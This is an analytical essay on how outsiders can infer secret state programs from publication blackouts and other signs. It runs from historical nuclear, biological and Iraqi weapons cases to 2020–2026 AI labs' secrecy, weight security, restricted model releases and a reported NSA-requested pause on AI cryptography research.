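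Openness can be staged. In March 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote to a Manhattan Project security officer about a German uranium paper that had just appeared in a journal, two years after it was written as a secret report. Taken at face value, the paper suggested that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that it might reflect "a deliberate or a feigned or an enforced ignorance". One old paper would have been easy to release as a decoy, but faking the timetables of every university would have required help from much of the profession.

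None of this had much effect on policy. The writer Thomas Powers, in a comment on the historian Alex Wellerstein's article *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013), says the British told General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, that a German bomb was unlikely but would not explain how they knew. Groves was suspicious and started his own investigation. According to the Nuclear Museum, the head of the project's scientific search in Europe, the Alsos mission, had established by November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. The American program was by then too large to stop. Walker finds it hard to imagine that the United States would have built the bomb at such cost without credible reports of a German project. A survey of lecture lists was unlikely to settle the matter, because missing a German program could have lost the war, which was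 far worse than spending money on a false alarm.

### What the Germans made of the American silence

The Manhattan Project left much larger traces. Its workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, according to Popp and colleagues. The contractor for one plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, interviewed some 400,000 people for construction jobs, and by the end of the war Oak Ridge was using almost 1% of the country's electricity. Yet German intelligence apparently had no idea the project existed.

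Wellerstein looked for evidence of what the Germans knew, mainly in transcripts from Farm Hall, the English country house where the British interned ten German scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. On August 4, two days before Hiroshima, Walther Gerlach, who administered the German project, told Heisenberg and Hahn that they had known "absolutely nothing" about uranium work in enemy countries and that the reports they received were absurd. When news of the bomb came, Heisenberg first thought it had nothing to do with uranium and that "some dilettante" had fooled the American government. The transcripts are imperfect evidence because only an English translation survives, the scientists may have suspected the microphones, and Kurt Diebner, who led a separate research group, said very little.

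Hahn remarked at Farm Hall that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. His date was slightly early, but the same silence had alarmed Flerov. Wellerstein found no sign that anyone in Germany had drawn Flerov's conclusion from it during the war. Powers argues that the Germans should also have inferred from the repeated Allied attacks on the heavy-water plant in Norway that the Allies feared a German bomb and were probably building their own.

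The clearest German inquiry came in early 1945, through a radio station that the Germans believed their own agent was running but that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) controlled. They asked where the Americans made heavy water, how they protected laboratory staff from neutrons, and what coatings they used on uranium rods. Wellerstein thinks the questions came from someone trying to build a reactor. Whoever wrote them did not ask about uranium enrichment and evidently did not know that the huge American reactors used graphite.

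Overconfidence explains part of the failure. The scientists at Farm Hall seem to have believed that their reactor research was ahead of everyone else's and that the Allies would want to buy it. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) reports that R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer, had guessed as much from how openly the Germans published. People who are sure they lead a field tend to take a rival's silence for a lack of results. The German spy networks were also badly compromised, and Powers adds that Heisenberg and his colleagues never warned the intelligence services to look for an Allied bomb.

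Groves made one modest attempt to deceive the Germans. In June 1944 his security staff wanted to use captured German agents to report that the United States was doing nothing on atomic energy. According to the historian Stan Norris, in another comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves preferred to have them say that certain people at certain universities were doing certain work, and he named people with no connection to the project. He thought a small academic effort would be more believable than none. Wellerstein replied that a well-coordinated enemy would still have asked where Fermi was.

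### The hunt for the Soviet bomb

After the war American analysts assumed that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb, so they mainly had to estimate when it would have one. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, describes the physicists and engineers who did this for the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates. Many had come from the Manhattan Project, and they hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers. But the Soviets had stopped discussing the subject openly when the Second World War broke out, and by March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out. This silence could not help the analysts date the bomb, because a program one year from its first test would have been as quiet as one five years away.

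Tracing people worked better. In June 1945 British intelligence learned that Nikolaus Riehl, an expert on making uranium metal, had left Germany for the Soviet Union with six colleagues. The Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz and others followed. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, by Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who took part in the search, describes how American and British officers found them by intercepting their letters home. In October 1946 Riehl wrote from Elektrostal, a town about 60 kilometers east of Moscow. A German physicist who had been there for a job interview then came to the West and reported that Riehl's group was making uranium metal on a production scale. After more such defections, the Soviet authorities censored the letters heavily and gave every scientist the same Moscow post box as a return address.

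The analysts learned to work with what the censors left in. If several people mentioned the same child's death or the same scarlet fever outbreak, they probably lived in the same place. One group of radiation biologists wrote constantly about the weather, so British analysts compared their remarks with Soviet weather charts and narrowed the location to a stretch of the Ural Mountains. Checking a traveler's account of his train journey against railroad timetables then put the group near Kyshtym, the site of the reactor that had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. The CIA also rearranged the 1951 Moscow telephone book by number and address, and found several hundred names under the numbers for Laboratory No. 2, including Kurchatov's and Flerov's.

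Most of this detective work came after the first Soviet test, but an important clue had arrived much earlier. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Steury says that so much calcium of that purity could only have been for a nuclear program. In July 1947 three freight cars of it left for Elektrostal, and the CIA obtained the shipping papers. The quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

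The analysts rejected the implication because they thought the Soviet Union had too little ore. A June 1947 report calculated that the calcium would supply two plutonium reactors, but noted that the estimated ore reserves could not support a project of that size. Those estimates rested on prewar geological surveys, and by 1946 the Soviets had begun to mine usable deposits in the Urals. The calcium was good evidence that the ore estimates were wrong, but the analysts relied on those estimates to discount it.

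American analysts' forecasts of the first Soviet bomb got worse as they studied the problem. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they called mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest remotely possible one. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, on Atomic Archive, mentions a report that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in 1947, which may have made a late date seem safer. A mid-1949 estimate in the National Security Archive noted signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium, but suggested that they might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract.

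The Soviet Union tested its bomb on August 29, 1949, nearly four years before the date U.S. intelligence had judged most probable and about ten months before the earliest date it had thought possible. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, recounts how the Americans found out. On September 3 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters and set off the 112th alert of a new detection system. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, so the alert alone meant little. More flights and chemical analysis of the debris established that a plutonium bomb had exploded. On September 20, three days before President Truman announced the test, the Office of Reports and Estimates issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

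Spying explains some of the error, since information from the Manhattan Project saved the Soviets a year or two, according to Burr. Much of it came from Fuchs, the same physicist who had reassured the British about Germany. When the German scientists came home in 1955 and described their theory of isotope separation to Western interrogators, their symbols matched the ones in Fuchs's wartime papers. But Lowenhaupt credits the early results of the search for the Germans with encouraging the Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test two years before anyone expected one.

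### Biopreparat, a program behind a working business

The Soviet biological weapons program was harder to detect than the bomb, because it needed no rare ore and its equipment also made vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had helped negotiate, came into force in 1975 and bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons. Shortly before, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, on paper a civilian organization for medical and industrial biotechnology. Its institutes developed weapons but also made real medicines. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people at its height.

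In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. In *Science* in 1994, he and his colleagues reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind from the laboratory, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain.

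The American government had accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty well before then, so the West had only partly missed the program. It missed Biopreparat itself and the size of the effort. The Sverdlovsk laboratory belonged to the military, and suspicion of it did not lead naturally to a network of civilian institutes. The usual signs could not help much either, because Soviet biologists seldom traveled freely in any case and secrecy rules covered a great deal of harmless work. Anyone applying Peierls's method to them would have had no open period to compare with the closed one.

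In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He revealed that the supposedly civilian organization was developing weapons, including antibiotic-resistant plague. British and American officials used his account to press for access, and in January 1991 they visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts maintained that the work was defensive. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and described a larger program than Pasechnik had been able to see from one institute. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the program had existed.

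Alibek's memoir also describes a Soviet false alarm. President Nixon had ended the American offensive program in 1969, but Soviet officials assumed he was lying and used the supposed American program to justify their own. In December 1991 Alibek toured American sites with a Soviet delegation, expecting to find weapons work. He saw disused buildings and medical research, and came away convinced that the program had ended.

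### Iraq before the 2003 invasion

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs under inspection. Inspectors soon found that Iraq's nuclear program had been much larger than Western intelligence had believed. For years Iraq also denied having had a biological weapons program. It was only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan, that Iraq admitted it had filled weapons with biological agents. This history made it hard to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt in 2002.

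American and British analysts read Iraqi concealment as evidence of weapons. Iraq's records had gaps, its officials delayed inspectors at the gates of sensitive sites, and its security services moved documents and watched scientists during interviews. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, played the UN Security Council intercepted conversations in which Iraqi officers discussed clearing things out before inspections. He presented the conversations as proof that Iraq was hiding banned weapons.

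The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found no evidence of plans for a new biological weapons program after 1996. The Butler Review, a British inquiry published in July 2004, concluded that Iraq had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons ready for use, and possibly none. Both found that Saddam hoped to revive banned programs once sanctions ended, and that Iraq had continued some prohibited procurement and missile work. Iraq was hiding things, but the analysts were wrong about the weapons.

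Iraq had several other reasons for secrecy. According to the Survey Group, Saddam saw Iran as his main enemy and wanted it to believe that Iraq might still have chemical weapons. He later told an FBI interrogator that he had feared showing weakness to Iran more than the consequences of keeping inspectors out. He also feared for his life, and an inspector who mapped a palace could help someone bomb it. This fear had some basis, since American intelligence had used the UN inspections in the 1990s to gather information on his security forces. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it could not prove its account when it finally told the truth.

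With motives like these, concealment was likely whether or not Iraq had weapons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Saddam's government would have obstructed inspectors with probability 0.95 if it had weapons and 0.8 if it had none. An observer who thought it 50% likely that Iraq had weapons should have raised that estimate to only 54% after seeing obstruction. *Misreading Intentions*, a CIA review written in 2006, reached much the same view without this calculation. It argued that analysts had concentrated on the weapons they were looking for and had given too little thought to what a frightened dictatorship would want to protect. It also noted that Iraq's admissions after Kamel's flight, which were a real move toward disclosure, had mainly persuaded analysts that Iraq was a skilled liar.

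A presidential commission on American intelligence reported in 2005 that analysts had taken an apparent increase in truck activity at Iraqi ammunition depots as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. Part of that increase appeared only because satellites were photographing the depots more often.

The inspectors returned in November 2002. By March 2003 they had carried out more than 700 inspections and found little beyond some empty chemical warheads and missiles that exceeded the permitted range. That should have made hidden stockpiles seem at least somewhat less likely, but many officials treated the failure to find any as further proof that Iraq hid them well. The Butler Review expressed surprise that neither policymakers nor the intelligence agencies had reassessed their evidence as the negative results accumulated. It also suspected that analysts had overreacted to having missed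 much of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991.

### The cases compared

In each of these cases, the evidence that settled the matter came from spies, defectors, a nuclear explosion or direct access to the sites.

| Case | Sign observed | Inference drawn | Truth | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bomb, seen by Flerov, 1942 | Fission papers missing from American journals | A secret bomb project | Correct | Spies' reports, then Hiroshima |
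| German bomb, seen by Peierls | Most physicists teaching as usual | Some research but no crash program | Correct | Alsos mission |
| American bomb, seen from Germany | Missing papers, attacks on heavy water | Almost none | Missed program | Hiroshima |
| Soviet bomb, to 1949 | Silence, German scientists' letters, calcium shipments | A bomb most probably in mid-1953 | Program real, date nearly four years late | Radioactive debris |
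| Soviet biological weapons | Anthrax outbreak, closed laboratories | A treaty violation of unknown size | Biopreparat largely missed | Pasechnik and Alibek |
| American biological weapons, seen from Moscow after 1969 | Distrust of Nixon's announcement more than any sign | A continuing secret program | False alarm | Visits to American sites in 1991 |
| Iraqi weapons, 2003 | Obstruction, missing records | Existing stocks and active programs | False alarm, though Iraq hid other things | Iraq Survey Group |

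The table cannot be used to calculate an error rate because its cases are not a random sample. Historians wrote about them because a war, a bomb or a scandal made them important. The table omits hidden programs that nobody ever discovered, as well as the many occasions when an analyst correctly decided that a foreign laboratory's silence meant nothing. Estimating how often a publication blackout is a false alarm would require a list of blackouts in many countries and fields, including those that happened only because a grant ran out or researchers changed subject.

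## 2020–2026: American AI companies and agencies restrict what they share

Between 2020 and 2023, the leading American laboratories stopped publishing how they built their largest AI models. No government had asked them to. They had begun to sell their models and did not want to help their competitors. The change could therefore count as a blackout with an innocent cause, even though it affected one topic at several institutions within about a year, as an observer looking for a hidden program would expect.

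### How the recipes disappeared

In May 2020, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described the language model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The paper reported that the model had 175 billion parameters, or weights, in 96 layers and was trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments). It also gave the share of training text from each source, the learning rates for eight sizes of model, and the total training computation, about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. But it identified two large collections of books only as Books1 and Books2, and OpenAI sold access to the model without releasing the weights.

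Google's researchers were just as open in 2022. In *PaLM*, Chowdhery and colleagues described a model with 540 billion parameters, broke down its training data by type, and explained how they handled sudden jumps in the model's error during training. This happened about 20 times, and each time they went back to a copy saved roughly 100 steps earlier and skipped the next few hundred batches of data.

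That spring Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published something more valuable to rivals. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula for the error *L* of a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

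The first term is error that no model can remove. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it gets more text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes the second term about 0.05 and the third about 0.25. Most of Gopher's avoidable error therefore came from too little text. With about the same computing budget, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text, and Chinchilla beat Gopher. GPT-3 had also been trained on too little text for its size, so the paper showed OpenAI and everyone else how to spend their money better.

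A year later this kind of publication had nearly ended. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training computation and data. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much. In May Google withheld the size of PaLM 2, though it had described the original PaLM in detail. The US government's first big demand on these companies was for more disclosure, at least to officials. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of very large models to report on them to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

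Google also changed its rules for publishing research. Tiku and De Vynck reported in the Washington Post in 2023 that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that February to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. Heikkilä and Morris of the Financial Times described a stricter system in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025), based on interviews with current and former researchers. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Some of the researchers interviewed said the company had also blocked papers because they made its models look bad. Google DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

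Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a rough measure of the trend, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies revealed least about training data and computation. The 2025 edition used partly different questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

Commercial motives explained the gap in publication well in 2023. A foreign analyst applying Flerov's reasoning that year could have inferred instead that Washington had taken over the field, because the stop was abrupt, the subject was exciting and the United States was at peace. But the authors were still giving interviews, changing jobs in public and promoting products that anyone could buy. Because those commercial motives have persisted, the same gap is now very weak evidence of a hidden program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that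 in 2020 a leading laboratory had a 60% chance of withholding its model designs if there was a hidden program and a 3% chance if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio would be 20. If those chances are now 95% and 90%, the ratio is about 1.06, and withholding raises a 5% suspicion only to about 5.3%.

A blackout could still be informative in subjects where the laboratories do publish, including tests of dangerous abilities, studies of how models work internally and, since 2026, mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results that it said an internal model had obtained, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. If such releases stopped, an analyst could compare the silence with the earlier period of publication, as Flerov did. Chinese companies that release their models' weights, often with long technical papers, provide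 another basis for comparison.

### What it takes to protect a model's weights

Even if a company stops publishing its methods, a thief who copies the weights has the finished model. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard guide to the problem, Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker its defenses should usually stop.

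| Security level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
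| SL5 | The most capable agencies on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The middle levels mostly require a company to keep the weights on a small number of systems, strictly limit who can read them, and watch its own staff. SL5 is much harder. Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could reach it yet, and that one would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how an attacker at that level might simultaneously hack the network, recruit staff at every rank, tamper with hardware before delivery, and read a building's power use and radio emissions for clues about the model inside.

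The defenses would resemble those of the sealed rooms and buildings where American agencies handle classified material. Armed guards control the doors, the walls may be thick concrete, and staff leave phones and fitness trackers outside. The computers are not connected to outside networks, and the owner would have to investigate their suppliers. Nevo told AI Frontiers that only the small groups working directly on the most advanced models would have to work this way, because most laboratory staff never need to read the full weights.

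The companies describe security well below SL5. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had adopted a new security standard for its model Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 controls. Two people must approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it slow to copy such a large file out. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels based on what a model can do, up to SL4 for one that could fully automate its AI research. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI has tightened its security since the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong rival model in January 2025. It introduced fingerprint scans, kept some systems offline, and blocked unapproved internet connections.

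A foreign analyst could read all this as preparation for a state project. The companies and the government openly give another explanation, that spies want the weights. RAND's security levels depend on who might attack, not on what the owner intends to do with the model, so tighter security mainly shows how much the owner thinks the model is worth to a thief. Proposals that states should sabotage one another's projects would give owners another defensive reason to tighten security.

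Taking a model offline might be more revealing. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody could extract its weights. A company therefore accepts some risk of theft when it sells its best model, but would lose the income from that model by isolating it completely. If a company did so for a long time without explanation, commercial motives would explain the decision poorly, and an observer would have more reason to ask who was funding the company.

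### Clearances and a guarded national project

Some employees of AI companies hold American security clearances, mainly because the companies sell to the government. When OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, it said that researchers with clearances would advise on the safety of work related to nuclear security. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to speed up clearances for people in the industry so that companies and intelligence agencies could share warnings about threats. In June it announced Claude Gov, a set of models that only people working in classified settings may use.

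These announcements show that the companies do secret work but reveal little about its scale. A cleared employee might be checking a chatbot for nuclear scientists or helping to build a weapon. There is no public evidence that any leading American laboratory requires clearances for all its research staff. Such a requirement would be much stronger evidence of a state project, because it would exclude people the company badly wants to employ. By some counts, nearly half of the best AI researchers originally came from China, and AI Frontiers notes that an ordinary government background check can take months or even years.

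Restricting information to small groups is weaker evidence of a hidden national program, because companies do it for commercial reasons. The Financial Times reported that while OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1, staff had to check that a colleague had been told about the project before discussing it in shared offices. DeepSeek's staff also work under secrecy rules.

Several Americans have proposed going further. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would start an AI project by 2027 or 2028 and that the core team would move into a secure facility. According to AI Frontiers, wartime scientists at Los Alamos lived behind fences under cover stories, and a similar place would probably not attract enough people now. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, said that top engineers told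 to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

An analyst abroad may reasonably raise the prior probability of a program because of these proposals, since people with some influence want one. But the analyst should also consider how public the discussion is. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order for the Genesis Mission, which uses government data and supercomputers to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The White House published the order on its website. Because this ambitious state effort is public, it can't be a hidden program unless it is cover for something else, and there is no public evidence that it is.

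### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack computers. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. A foreign analyst could infer that the United States now had a cyberweapon that its rivals could not examine. Anthropic said it restricted access to give defenders a head start.

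Outside evidence partly supports that explanation. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI concluded that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. The danger was therefore not just a pretext. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The delay of about two months fits a plan to give defenders a head start better than a plan to keep the technology for the state, though the state could also have used the delay.

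Three days after that launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats these actions as licensing in practice, although a June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

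The export order was stronger evidence of state involvement than anything the companies had done. An analyst in Beijing could infer that Washington now regarded leading models as strategic goods and was willing to take them off the market. But the order does not fit a secret takeover well. The government acted against products that customers were already using, so the withdrawal was impossible to hide, and it let the company sell them again after 19 days. A public dispute over security and control of releases explains those facts more easily. The models' return doesn't show whether any agency kept a copy for its own use.

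The testing arrangements are more secret. The June order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He said the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

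Here an analyst has good grounds to conclude that American intelligence learns what new models can do before anyone else outside the companies. Testing alone doesn't show whether the agency also uses the models for its own operations. The government has an ordinary reason to withhold the details, since published tests would show developers what to prepare for and might reveal trade secrets. VandeHei could not say why officials kept the heavier regulation secret.

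### The pause in cryptography research

Encryption keeps messages and payments private with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. Much of the internet uses RSA, which depends on large numbers being hard to factor, or elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved post-quantum standards based on other mathematics. In 2026 AI models became good enough at mathematics to threaten some of the older systems sooner than quantum computers would.

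According to VandeHei, the companies and the administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One fear was that China might steal the work.

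The first public sign of a pause came on November 30, when The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes more of the report, including Chen's warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The forbidden subjects included factoring, so the ban also covered a good deal of ordinary mathematics.

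On December 2 the NSA and two other federal offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the operators of classified systems to move to post-quantum cryptography at once. Eight technology companies backed the government's push. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the agency "quite rare".

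The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. It added that the agency wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to a summary on the news site Digg. Two anonymous sources told Reuters, in a story reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that Google had also paused, bringing its cryptography research nearly to a standstill in November. One of them said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. VandeHei, however, found it unclear whether every company had complied.

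By the same account, the NSA is considering rules that would require government clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency see any important finding first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Governments often require clearances for secret contract work but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. If the government classified their results, some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

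### What the companies said on December 5

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had promptly told the government and had since consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

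The two companies announced that they had limited access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedules.

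The statement mentions neither a pause nor a request for one. The companies defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is hard to reconcile with reports that both had stopped such research. They might have paused some projects while still testing new models, or obeyed a request they disliked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more supportive on a podcast broadcast the next day, saying the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

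### Reading the silence from outside

A foreign analyst would have had trouble detecting the pause from publications. Anthropic kept publishing work on cryptography after its pause reportedly began in October. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) recounts how Anthropic researchers claimed a prize on October 15 for discovering how the NSA had generated the numbers behind a family of standard elliptic curves in the late 1990s. On November 30 the company published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Neither result threatened systems in use. An analyst who counted cryptography papers would have seen an active laboratory, and only one who expected papers on attacking elliptic curves could have noticed that they were missing. There is no sign that Anthropic published the work as a decoy, and it may have finished much of it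 before the pause.

After the NSA issued its advisory, outsiders tried to infer the secret behind it from what it included and omitted. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, made one careful attempt in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. The agency had told organizations to look for systems that used certain algorithms. Its list covered the common 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, but not RSA, and it accepted RSA and a larger curve as temporary substitutes. Valsorda inferred that someone had found a serious weakness in the 256-bit curves. He also reasoned that the attack must work on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be urgent only after a large advance in quantum computing, and the agency mentioned none.

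The list behind his inference might also have appeared in a routine warning. The NSA described the listed algorithms as ones that its standards for classified systems did not approve, and those standards already excluded the 256-bit curves. The stronger evidence was the agency's haste, which led it to accept a combination of old and new encryption that it had previously advised against. The security writer Bruce Schneier later said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken, though cryptographers call an algorithm "broken" if any attack on it is easier than expected, even if the attack is impractical. Neither the government nor the companies had confirmed which algorithms were affected.

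The experts' silence was harder to interpret because outsiders could not tell who knew the details of the undisclosed findings and who did not. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, noted that academic cryptographers had said little about the findings. He understood that those who knew the details had promised secrecy and might lose access to information if they spoke. Others presumably stayed silent because they did not know the details.

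The NSA's purpose is more disputed than its involvement. An analyst could suspect that the agency wanted to keep a code-breaking method for itself, and Soghoian raises the possibility that it had known of the weaknesses for years. The defensive explanation is that publication would help criminals and foreign states attack the vulnerable systems before anyone could replace them. The public warning favors this explanation, because an agency that wanted to keep reading foreign messages through a secret weakness would have had good reason not to push the whole world to stop using the weak systems. But the warning does not settle the matter, since the agency could still decrypt messages it had already recorded.

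The agency has also long sought this kind of control. Around 1980 its director, Bobby Inman, wanted to review academic papers on cryptography before publication, and in 1981 a committee of academics recommended a voluntary system. Given that history, the agency is likely to request secrecy whenever outsiders make progress in code-breaking, whether or not there is a crash program.

Unlike a crash program, the pause stopped work. One of the Reuters sources complained that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to it, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Observers abroad would see no papers from a laboratory on a subject whether it had stopped the work or moved it to a secret team. The reported request meets at most part of the strict test for a government-led project. It comes close to the power to stop one line of research, but no public evidence shows the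 NSA taking over the models or directing a larger effort with them.

### How long the restrictions stayed secret

These restrictions also differ from a hidden program in how quickly most of them became public.

| Restriction | When it took effect | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview limited to selected organizations | April 2026 | Anthropic announced it |
| Two Anthropic models withdrawn | June 12 to July 1, 2026 | Customers lost access |
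| Government testing before release | After the June 2026 order | The order was public, but the details were still secret in November |
| Anthropic's cryptography pause | October 2026 | The New York Times, December 3 |
| Google's cryptography pause | November 2026 | Reuters, by December 7 |
| OpenAI's cryptography pause | Shortly before November 30, 2026 | The Information, November 30 |

The cryptography discussions are the main exception, since they stayed secret from the summer until the end of November. They were easy to hide because they involved few people and no construction, and a researcher who stops working on a problem doesn't noticeably change electricity use. A crash program would need far more people and equipment, and many employees of American companies talk to reporters and to one another. Even so, the leaks revealed that there was a pause much more readily than they revealed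 the mathematics behind it.

The table omits any restriction that nobody has reported, and VandeHei did not identify the models that the administration had rejected or pulled back.

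## 2025–2026: deterrence proposals that depend on detecting secret projects

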